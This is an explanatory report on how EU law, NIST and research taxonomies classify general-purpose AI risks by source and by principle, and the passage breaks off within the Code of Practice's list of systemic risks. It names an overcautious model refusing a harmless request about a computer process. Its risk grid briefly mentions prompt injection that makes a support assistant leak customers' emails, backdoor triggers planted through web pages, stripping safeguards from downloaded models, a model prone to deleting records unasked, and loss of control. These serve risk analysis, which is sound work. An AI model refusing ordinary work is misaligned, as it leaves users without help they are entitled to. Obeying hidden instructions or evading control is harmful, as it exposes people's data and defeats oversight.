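# Classifying the risks of general-purpose AI models by source and by principle: human oversight, robustness, privacy and non-discrimination

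## General-purpose models, risk sources and the four principles

A general-purpose AI model performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best-known kind. One such model may draft letters, translate contracts, sort job applications and answer a bank's customers, and it can go wrong in any of these tasks. It may state falsehoods, reveal personal data, treat one group worse than another, or act in ways that the people in charge cannot follow or stop.

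Researchers, companies and regulators sort these risks into taxonomies, which are classifications with stated rules for placing each item. Some taxonomies classify a risk by its source, such as the training data or the way a company releases its model, and others by what it threatens, such as privacy. Regulators and companies now base risk assessments on both kinds, especially in the European Union, where the AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for general-purpose models.

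### Models, systems and the companies that supply them

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a developer still uses only for research or prototyping. It sets no numerical threshold, so a company cannot easily tell from it whether its own model counts.

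The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for which models count as general-purpose. A model counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The number of operations reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data, because it grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) multiplied by the amount of data. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about as many operations as the threshold. The Commission concedes that this is an imperfect proxy for generality and allows exceptions both ways. A speech-transcription model trained with ten times the threshold is not general-purpose if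 transcription is all it does well, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes models from AI systems in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). A model is a mathematical representation, a set of parameters that capture the patterns in its training data. An AI system is the model together with the interface, tools and other software that make it usable. One system may contain several models. In a voice translator, one model might turn speech into text, a second translate the text and a third speak the result, and an error in any of them could cause a wrong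 translation.

Under the Act, a provider develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system in its own work. Suppose company A trains a language model, software firm B connects it to a chat window and sells the result as a customer-service chatbot, and online shop C puts the chatbot on its website. A is the provider of the model, B is the provider of the system (a "downstream provider", in the Act's terms) and C is the deployer. A shopper who types a question is not a deployer, because private use does not count. If B also trains the model further on old support conversations, it rarely becomes the provider of a new model, because according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modification would have to use more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

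Because of this supply chain, one model's fault can reach many products. If A's model has a weakness, every firm that builds on it starts with that weakness. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, warned in a 2024 submission to an EU consultation that general-purpose models can become "singular points of failure". It also described a "homogeneity problem", in which the same error repeats everywhere as fewer and fewer models inform more and more decisions. Suppose, for example, that ten employers each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. The chance that all ten reject that person is one in ten billion if they err independently, but one in ten if they all rely on the same model and it gives the same result each time.

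Real cases will usually lie between these extremes. Firm B can filter what the model writes or withhold data from it, and a weakness in legal reasoning may never affect a shoe shop. ALLAI makes a structural argument and gives no count of the products that a shared fault has affected. But it does identify a practical difficulty, since many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are technical and often only the model's provider can meet them. The Act therefore obliges model providers to give downstream firms documentation on what the model can and cannot do, with exemptions for some open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities.

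### The parts of a risk

In the AI Act, risk means the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Probability has to be stated for a given amount of use. A chatbot that leaks personal data once in a million conversations will probably never do so in a small shop, but it will leak data about once a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Severity covers how badly the harm affects people, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. The same output can cause harm of very different severity. Revealing a customer's home address to a stranger may be a nuisance for most people but life-threatening for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

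Likelihood and severity measure a risk but do not explain how it arises. For that the EDPS borrows four terms from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, and the leaked address can illustrate them:

- The **source** is what gives rise to the risk. Here it might be customer records in the training data.
- The **event** is what happens: the chatbot shows one customer's address to another.
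- The **consequence** is the harm that follows, such as harassment, identity theft or simply the loss of confidentiality.
- The **control** is a measure that makes the event less likely or its consequences milder. The provider could strip addresses from the training data, or the shop could make customers log in.

The EDPS uses these terms narrowly. In its guidance, the source is always the processing of personal data, and the event is always a failure to comply with a provision of data protection law. The EDPS explains that it uses compliance as a proxy for the real aim of protecting people's rights. An assessor can check compliance before anyone is harmed, but some breaches harm no one, and a company that follows every rule can still harm people. A classification that covers more than data protection also needs a broader definition of a risk source. It can define one as any factor that can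 give rise to a risk, alone or with others, including a model's capabilities, how its provider releases it and how people use it.

The AI Act also uses the word "risk" for its levels of regulation, which apply to kinds of application. In *Risk levels*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, lists customer-service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risks and face few or no rules under the Act. This classification concerns chatbots in general. Shop C still may not leak an address, because data protection law applies alongside the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, restates that both apply and leaves the Act's definitions of model, system, provider, deployer and risk unchanged.

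### Seven requirements and the four treated here

The principles come from a group of experts. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, business and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in the group's view, is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

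1. human agency and oversight (people make their own informed decisions and keep control of the system)
2. technical robustness and safety (the system works reliably and withstands attacks)
3. privacy and data governance (personal data stay protected, and the data are sound)
4. transparency (people can trace what the system does and know that they are dealing with AI)
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness (the system is free of unfair bias and open to everyone)
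6. societal and environmental well-being (it benefits people at large, later generations included, and spares the environment)
7. accountability (somebody answers for the results, and those who suffer harm can obtain redress)

Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, retrace how the experts arrived at this list. They began with fundamental rights, drew four ethical principles from them (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability), and developed these into the seven requirements, which were refined after a public consultation. The list is therefore based on an argument about values, not on accident counts or model tests, and regulators cannot learn from it how often AI systems fall short of any requirement.

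The EU's legislators included the list in *Recital 27* of the AI Act. Recitals form the preamble of a law and help courts and authorities interpret its articles, but they create no duties of their own. The legislators call the seven items "non-binding ethical principles", which should be applied in the design and use of AI models "when possible" and should in any case form the basis for codes of conduct. The qualification "when possible" makes sense because the experts wrote the principles for systems. A model without an interface has no user and no overseer, and whether anyone can stop it depends on what a company builds around it.

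A breach of a principle may therefore be only a failure to meet an ethical standard, which carries no penalty by itself, or it may also violate a binding rule in the AI Act or in older law on data protection or equal treatment.

Human oversight, the first of the four principles, is the ability of people to understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system. The guidelines name three arrangements for it. A person "in the loop" can intervene in each decision, a person "on the loop" watches the system as it runs, and a person "in command" decides whether to use it at all. The principle is breached when the people responsible cannot, in practice, understand, monitor, correct or stop the system. For example, a caseworker who must approve two hundred automated recommendations an hour is formally in the loop but has no time to correct any of them, which is a breach even if all the recommendations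 are right.

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep performing correctly when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. The expert group included accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, while the recital emphasizes resilience against attempts to alter what a system does. Breaches include hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and cases where a model ignores its safety rules after a cleverly worded request. This principle has the least definite boundary of the four. Every model makes some mistakes, so a single wrong answer is little evidence of a breach until someone sets an acceptable error rate for the task.

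For privacy, the boundary is mostly legal. Under the recital, the development and use of AI systems should follow privacy and data protection rules, and the data should meet high standards of quality and integrity. The obvious breach is disclosing someone's data to a person with no right to it, but a breach can also occur without disclosure. The EDPS also lists as risks the indiscriminate collection of personal data and the failure to delete a person's data completely after a valid request.

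Non-discrimination forbids unfair differences in how a system treats people. In the guidelines, the experts wrote that unfair bias "must be avoided", without limiting this to unlawful bias, whereas the recital covers discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that EU or national law prohibits. On the narrower reading, a system breaches the principle only if it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, or if an apparently neutral rule puts such a group at a disadvantage without good justification. A measured gap between groups is evidence of a breach, but any justification still needs examining.

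### One leaked address, sorted twice

The same chatbot shows how the two ways of sorting work together. A shopper asks about a delivery, and the reply contains another customer's home address. The principle breached is privacy, but the source of the risk depends on how the address got into the reply, which the shopper can't tell from the screen. The model may have memorised the address, meaning that it stored this piece of its training text and can reproduce it. Or the shop may have connected the chatbot to its whole customer file without a check on who is asking. Small changes to the example would put it in other categories.

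| How the address got into the reply | Risk source | Who can correct it | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces text from its training | Training data and model | Provider of the model | Privacy |
| The chatbot can read every customer's record | Access rights in the system | Provider of the system, deployer | Privacy |
| A user talks the chatbot past an access check | Misuse, together with weak defences | Providers of the system and the model | Privacy and robustness |
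| The model invents an address and gives it as the customer's | Model | Provider of the model, in part the provider of the system | Robustness, and accuracy under data protection law |

The source of a risk shows who can repair the fault, while the principle shows which right is at stake and therefore which authority should take an interest. Both are needed. For example, the first two rows share a principle but need different repairs, so a regulator who knew only that privacy had been harmed might order the wrong company to act.

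The last two rows show that one incident can fall under several principles. Mentxaka and colleagues accept this in their taxonomy of AI's effects on democracy, in which a case gets a primary label for its dominant effect and secondary labels for the rest. They also say that nobody has yet validated the framework empirically. Official lists can match the four principles even more loosely. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council named bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency as risks inherent to AI systems. Three of the five concern robustness, and the list omits privacy and human oversight, although the Parliament and Council did not claim that it was complete.

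A table of risks can give a rare fault and a common one the same amount of space. This matters more now because, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use fines to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. Each category therefore needs an assessment of what evidence supports it and whether that evidence is good enough for a regulator to act on.

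## What reviews of published taxonomies found

Researchers, companies and public bodies have published dozens of lists of AI risks, most of them since 2020, and a few teams have merged these lists into larger ones. A regulator can use these reviews to see which risks have been identified, what they are called, and which ones most lists leave out. The reviewers read documents and do not test models, so their counts measure how much attention a risk gets.

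### Building the MIT repository

The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers in April 2024. They looked for documents that combined a term for AI with a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They kept those that proposed a new classification covering several kinds of risk, and rejected any that were not in English or were limited to one sector, product or category of risk. A detailed taxonomy of privacy attacks, for example, would not have qualified.

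Two authors screened the results with software that learned from their decisions and ranked the most promising records first. They stopped after seeing fifty irrelevant records in a row and meeting some further conditions. The method nearly missed a paper they already knew was relevant, because the first ranking model had placed it several thousand records further down. A second model surfaced it almost immediately. The team then followed the references and citations of the documents it had found, and asked those documents' authors what was missing.

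Five authors copied each risk into a spreadsheet in its original wording, with the page number. To sort the risks, the team tried to fit them into an existing taxonomy and repeatedly revised its categories until they fit. The team did this twice, because some of the published lists classify causes and others classify harms, and no single scheme could hold both. It started with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI for causes, and a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues for harms. Weidinger's six areas did not cover plain system failure, so the team added the domain that now contains robustness.

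The first version, of August 2024, listed 777 risks from 43 documents. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added 13 documents in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine more in December 2025. A March 2026 revision of the paper lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still listed 74 documents in June 2026. The total more than doubled because the team read more documents, and longer ones, so the growth does not measure a change in how dangerous AI is. The 31 later documents contributed about 31 risks each, compared with 18 for the original 43.

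### Causes, domains and what the counts mean

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes it), intention (whether the outcome was expected) and timing (whether it occurs before or after deployment). Each risk gets one value per category, with "other" for unclear or mixed cases. For example, a person using a chatbot to write fake news for political gain is a human, intentional, post-deployment risk. This combination is the most common, with 18% of all entries, followed by unintentional actions of deployed AI systems, with 14%.

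Overall, the literature attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. In the first version the gap was wider, at 51% against 34%. Intentional and unintentional risks are equally common, at 35% each. Only 13% of the entries concern the period before deployment, while 62% concern the period after. Slattery and colleagues worry that this imbalance could distract from dangers during development, though they add that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are. The 13% may also understate how many risks begin early. For example, a model memorises an address during training, but a document about the leak will usually describe what happens to users later.

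The coders followed each document's wording and did not infer causes. In IBM's AI Risk Atlas, one of the 74 documents, they recorded risks caused by humans and by AI, both before and after deployment, but none presented as intentional. This reflects IBM's wording, and another company could describe the same attacks as deliberate.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm. Its seven domains cover discrimination and toxic content; privacy and security; false information; deliberate misuse; the way people interact with AI; harm to society, the economy and the environment; and the safety and failures of AI systems themselves. These contain 24 subdomains, the original 23 and one the MIT team later added for risks from interactions between AI systems. Eight subdomains match the four principles of human oversight, robustness, privacy and non-discrimination only approximately, because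 the team did not sort by principle.

| Principle | Closest MIT subdomain | Share of risks, first version and now | Share of documents, first version and now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Overreliance and unsafe use | 5%, 4% | 24%, 33% |
| Human oversight | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 4%, 3% | 27%, 34% |
| Robustness | Lack of capability or robustness | 9%, 8% | 59%, 56% |
| Robustness | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7%, 7% | 32%, 34% |
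| Robustness | False or misleading information | 5%, 3% | 39%, 37% |
| Privacy | Obtaining, leaking or inferring sensitive information | 7%, 5% | 61%, 56% |
| Non-discrimination | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 8%, 6% | 63%, 63% |
| Non-discrimination | Unequal performance across groups | 2%, 1% | 20%, 16% |

More than half of the documents mention privacy, unfair discrimination and a lack of robustness, but only about a third mention either of the subdomains on human oversight. This difference doesn't show that failures of oversight are rarer or matter less. Authors may write about a risk because it is likely, but also because it is easy to explain, because data on it are available, or because an earlier list included it. For example, counting documents would rank a risk that appears in sixty documents and has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a given year above a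 risk that appears in two documents and has a one-in-a-hundred chance.

The shares can also mislead. Privacy fell from 7% of the entries to 5%, but the number of privacy entries rose from fewer than 60 to roughly 75, because the database as a whole grew faster. Some risks are counted more than once. Weidinger is the first author of three closely related documents among the 74, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so a risk that appears in all three is counted three times. Every entry also has the same weight, regardless of the evidence behind it. Two of the documents added in December 2025 are based on collections of 499 and 135 real incidents, while others are based on argument alone.

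Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. They have also not tested whether outsiders would put a new risk in the same category as they would. In a trial, the two screeners agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 records, but only one person categorized each risk, discussing doubtful cases with the team.

The count of missing risks is more reliable, because it requires no estimate of likelihood. The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and even the broadest covers 20. A company that bases its risk assessment on one published list will therefore probably overlook whole kinds of risk, and using the repository is a good way to avoid this. Other researchers have begun to use its categories, including in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. *Mapping the AI Governance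 Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that MIT researchers have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks, industries and other matters. That mapping can show which risks lawmakers address, which is again a measure of attention.

### Separating harms from their sources

"Biased training data" and "discrimination" can describe the same problem, the first naming its source and the second the harm it causes. A list that includes both without distinguishing them makes one problem look like two. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by listing types of risk and sources of risk in separate tables. It uses the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and examines how academic writing describes such large-scale risks.

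The search of three databases returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced these to 86. The search terms included "catastrophic", "existential", "systemic" and "societal" risk, so the search was unlikely to find documents about harms to individuals, such as a chatbot leaking a customer's address, even if those harms were frequent.

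The team drew 13 types of risk from the 86 documents: discrimination, fundamental rights, democracy, governance, power, control, information, security, warfare, the economy, the environment, harms to non-humans and irreversible change. The second table lists 50 sources of risk, including opaque networks, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong), races between developers and energy-intensive training. The tables cover the four principles in different ways. Discrimination is listed as a type of risk, while limited human oversight and weak resistance to manipulated inputs are listed as sources. Privacy has no entry of its own, although the sources include surveillance and the types include the erosion of fundamental rights.

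Breaching a principle can be one step in a causal chain that leads to further harm. If nobody can stop an automated trading system in time, that breaches the oversight principle and is also a source of a much larger harm, a market crash. An assessor therefore has to decide which harm to assess before calling something a source.

The two tables do not show which source leads to which type, so the user has to work out which of the 650 possible pairs (50 sources and 13 types) are real. Some sources also overlap heavily. The ability to persuade and the widespread use of persuasion tools are separate entries, as are AI objectives misaligned with human intentions and indifference to human values. Anyone who scores each source and adds up the scores will count some dangers twice. Uuk and colleagues based this first version on a rapid reading of the documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed.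 They take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) goes into more engineering detail. It uses "risk source" in the broad sense and pairs the sources with measures against them. The order roughly follows the life of a model, from development and evaluation through deployment to effects on society. The EU's Code of Practice for model providers also lists sources, but it is part of a regulatory scheme, whereas this catalogue is neutral between regulations. Gipiškis and colleagues have placed it in the public domain so that standards writers can copy it directly.

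The entries on data show the level of detail:

- A very large collection of web pages is hard to filter, so false, toxic or deliberately planted text gets into the training data. Strict filtering also discards a lot of good text.
- When organisations share data without documentation, one of them may change the format and make the data unusable for the others, or leave them unaware of its limits.
- People who label or merge data without knowing the subject can build in wrong assumptions.
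- Poor quality control can let test questions slip into the training data, after which the model's test scores mean little.

Gipiškis and colleagues write that their categorisation "is not intended to serve as a taxonomy". They offer it as an aid to searching, and say that many items could go in several places and that readers may choose their own scheme (an appendix gives one as an example). This suits a catalogue designed as a checklist for engineers who want to be sure they have not overlooked anything. Overlaps would change the result of a count or a risk score, but in a checklist they only mean that someone spends a few extra minutes looking at the same problem twice.

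The catalogue also separates what a measure is from when a provider should use it. The authors consider it partly a moral judgement whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and think a provider's engineers or managers should not make that judgement by themselves. A few items are both remedies and sources of risk, because a measure can fail or create new risks.

These lists largely agree, but they are not independent, so their agreement reflects a shared vocabulary more than separate confirmation. The MIT repository includes the taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues, the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, and the American profile for generative AI discussed below. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery are also co-authors of both the MIT paper and the taxonomy of systemic risks.

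### Linking risks to principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) links risks to the principles they threaten, which neither the MIT domains nor Uuk's tables do. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Three concern how well a system works: "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". Two concern whether people can follow what it does and hold someone responsible: "explainable and interpretable" and "accountable and transparent". The other two are fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check, and the protection of privacy. All seven belong to NIST's voluntary risk management framework. In July 2024, NIST applied the framework to generative AI in a companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. It defines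 twelve risks and lists the characteristics that each one affects.

The twelve risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenization; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and value chain and component integration. NIST links the weapons risk, for instance, to two characteristics, "safe" and "explainable and interpretable". A provider that finds this risk in its model knows to examine those two characteristics, but the link doesn't show how strongly the risk affects either.

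Privacy and non-discrimination have close counterparts among NIST's seven characteristics. Robustness is split between "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". Human oversight has no characteristic of its own. The closest match is the risk called human-AI configuration, which covers cases where people rely too much on a system or become emotionally entangled with it. A European company that translated its oversight duties into NIST's terms could easily omit some of them.

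NIST considered only risks for which empirical evidence existed at the time, a stricter rule than Uuk and colleagues applied. This makes NIST's list more useful to a regulator who needs grounds for acting, but it also means the list reflects the models of 2024. On weapons, for example, NIST cited studies in which language models gave little help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, and newer models would need to be studied again.

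NIST had started a revision but not finished it by mid-2026. In June, its page *AI Risk Management Framework* stated that version 1.0 "is being revised" and still gave the July 2024 release as the profile for generative AI. The only new profile it mentioned was an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure. In November 2026, NIST's page *Trustworthy and responsible SI* listed the same seven characteristics, though NIST now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". That month NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. The draft covers one part of robustness in more detail and does not replace the twelve risks.

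Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, begin with eight principles and look for risks under each: fairness, privacy, explainability, robustness, safety, truthfulness, governance and sustainability. They argue that general-purpose systems are harder to make trustworthy than task-specific ones because of the "degree of freedom in output", meaning how many values can vary independently in the answer to a single input. A spam filter returns one value, spam or not spam. A program that summarises a text by picking out sentences has more freedom, but the length of the text limits it. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of a hundred pieces, so nobody can check them all in advance.

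The clearest difference is in how much control the provider has over the output. If a search engine returns a page with instructions for making nerve gas, its operator can remove the page from the index. If a language model has learned the instructions, the provider can train it to refuse, but a cleverly worded request may still extract them, and methods for making a model forget are immature. The systems also differ in how they handle uncertainty. A search engine may return no results for an obscure health supplement, whereas a language model may produce false claims about its benefits. Neural models can also be less fair. Hungarian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and a rule-based translator can print both, but a neural one may use "he" for a doctor.

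The review illustrates these failures but does not measure how often each occurs. Its examples also fit the thesis imperfectly. The review places the neural translator on the high-freedom side although it performs only one task, so the contrast is between open-ended and fixed output, and some task-specific systems have open-ended output. Fixed output does not guarantee fairness. A program that can only answer "invite" or "reject" may still reject more women than men, even if its errors are easier to count. Some older systems avoid mistakes by doing less. In one example, the rule-based translator leaves a Kyrgyz sentence untranslated, while the neural one makes up the title of a film. Still, the review establishes that tests of a chatbot can only sample its possible answers.

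The eight principles also overlap. Patro and colleagues discuss one hallucination, the invented health benefits, under robustness and another, an invented dataset, under truthfulness. They treat prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a system reads, as a privacy risk, while the MIT taxonomy has a subdomain for attacks on AI systems. One review can therefore count a failure under privacy that another counts under security.

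### A grid of sources and principles

The grid below shows such overlaps. Its columns are the four principles, and its rows are four places where a failure can begin: data, training, release and use. Data is the material a model learns from. Training is how the developer turns that material into a model, including later safety training. Release covers how the provider makes the model available and what it tells others about the model. Use covers what deployers, users and attackers do with it. The eight failures in the grid are mostly adapted from the reviews, and two of them appear in two cells.

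| Source | Human oversight | Robustness | Privacy | Non-discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | | Planted web pages teach the model a hidden trigger | A memorised review of a clinic names a patient | Training text covers few languages, and answers in others are worse |
| Training | | Excessive safety training makes the model refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process | A memorised review of a clinic names a patient | |
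| Release | The provider leaves known weaknesses out of the documentation, so deployers do not know what to watch for | Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards | | |
| Use | A shop lets a chatbot grant refunds that no employee can stop | A hidden instruction makes a support assistant reveal customers' email addresses | A hidden instruction makes a support assistant reveal customers' email addresses | |

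The memorised review concerns one principle, privacy, but the risk has two sources. The review was in the data, and the model's ability to repeat it also depends on the training. The provider could remove the name from the data or train the model in a way that makes it memorise less. The hidden instruction has a single source and concerns both robustness and privacy, because the assistant does not withstand the attack and discloses personal data. A security test that checked only whether the assistant obeyed the instruction could miss how much data it disclosed.

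Eight failures therefore fill ten cells. If each failure has a 1% chance of happening in a given month, the expected number is 0.08 a month, but adding up the cells would give 0.10, which is 25% too high. The MIT team avoids this within its own database by putting each risk only in the most relevant category. This keeps the total correct but loses information, because the hidden instruction would be recorded as an attack or as a loss of privacy, but not both. An assessor can keep both the correct total and all the categories by giving each failure an ID number, entering it in every cell where it belongs, and counting each ID number once. Mentxaka and colleagues' primary and secondary labels serve much the same purpose.

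Six cells are empty only because none of the eight examples belongs in them. A provider that tested its model for bias only in English and then launched it worldwide would belong in the cell for release and non-discrimination.

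## How the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice sort these risks

The categories in the AI Act and its Code of Practice determine which risks a company has to look for, so they matter more in practice than research taxonomies, which no company has to follow. The Act treats systems and models separately. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, while other articles require providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. The Code, which is voluntary, specifies those systemic risks.

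These texts show which risks the legislators named and what duties they attached to them, but not how often a model discriminates or leaks data, or whether the duties help.

### Risk sources in Articles 9 to 15

The articles on high-risk systems are continuous legal prose and contain no list of risks. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, extracted such a list in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. They first split the text into single obligations, using the words "shall", "must" and "may" as markers. For example, Article 9 states in one sentence that high-risk systems shall be tested and in the next what the testing shall ensure, so these count as two requirements. Where an article gives a list under a shared opening, each item counts separately.

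This produced 111 candidates. The team then dropped seven permissions, six sentences that do not address providers or deployers, seven that just introduce a list, and four from Article 8, which only tells providers to comply with the articles after it. That left 87 requirements.

Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research independently sorted the 87 requirements by whether each addresses a risk source specific to AI, prescribes a process or demands a document. They practised on 21 requirements until they agreed well enough. The raters gave a confidence level with every label, and each requirement went into the category with the highest total confidence, so one confident rater (a weight of 1.00) could outvote two hesitant ones (0.33 each).

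| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk source | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

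Only 27 requirements, or 31.03%, directly address AI-specific risk sources. This percentage reflects how the law is worded and is a poor measure of how much it protects people. None of the 27 is in Article 9, although that article obliges providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks, which may cover more hazards than the 27 together. Putting the 14 documentation duties of Article 13 into one sentence would have raised the share to 36% without changing what providers must do.

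The four raters sorted fairly consistently. Their agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest, at 0.61, for the category that matters most here, and one pair of raters reached only 0.46 on it. All four work at the same institution, and lawyers might sort differently.

The raters also named the risk source behind each relevant requirement, and two researchers merged their 107 labels into 40 sources in three clusters:

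- **Data and data governance** has 17 sources, including wrong labels, unrepresentative data and harmful bias in the data.
- **Human-AI interaction** has 13, including automation bias and the lack of a way to stop the system.
- **Technical and cybersecurity risks** number 10, including poor accuracy, poisoned training data and bias that reinforces itself when a system learns from its own output.

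Human oversight is well covered, with eight sources from Article 14 alone. Robustness accounts for most of the technical cluster, and bias appears in all three clusters. Privacy has a much narrower basis, because the three sources on sensitive information all come from one paragraph of Article 10. In its original wording, that paragraph allowed providers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The legislators left most privacy issues to data protection law.

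Schnitzer and colleagues call their list a minimum and note that it lacks distribution shift (conditions in use that differ from those in training) and emergent behaviour, which most risk taxonomies cover. They also say explainability is missing, although one of their 40 risk sources is output that people cannot interpret. The study does not cover the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties it does analyse to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

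### What counts as a systemic risk

For general-purpose models, the central definition is Article 3(65) of the Act. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
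3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it.

A chatbot that reveals one customer's address would not meet the second condition, even if the consequences for that customer were grave. A flaw that made the same model reveal addresses in thousands of products might meet the second and third conditions, but whether it met the first would still be debatable.

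Only some providers must assess such risks. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, considering factors such as the number of users.

Recital 110 lists major accidents, effects on democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content as examples of systemic risks. It also notes that international approaches have identified a need "to pay attention to" dangers including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful bias and discrimination, and harm to privacy. Systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and depend partly on its reliability, fairness, security and autonomy and on whether someone can remove its guardrails. All four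 principles therefore appear in the recital in some form. But a need to pay attention to a danger does not make every instance of it a systemic risk, and a recital cannot remove a condition that an article sets.

### The lists in Appendix 1 of the Code

The Act obliges providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. The Code is meant to clarify this. Independent experts appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs drafted its safety and security chapter over nine months. The final text, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, classifies risks in Appendix 1.

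The appendix begins with five types of risk taken from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters acknowledge that these types overlap. The appendix then gives examples, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, critical infrastructure and democratic processes.

The Code then lists the characteristics that make a risk systemic. The three conditions of Article 3(65) are "essential". Six others contribute, such as high speed, chain reactions, damage that is hard to reverse, and a risk that grows with the model's capabilities.

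The appendix then lists possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. Providers may add more. Suppose a shop connects a model to its customer database. The model's skill at writing database commands is a capability, a tendency to delete records without asking is a propensity, and its access to the database is an affordance. None of the listed sources is a risk in itself. The ability to write database commands is useful, and becomes dangerous only in combination with something else, such as the tendency to delete records.

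Finally, the appendix specifies four systemic risks that every provider under this chapter must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
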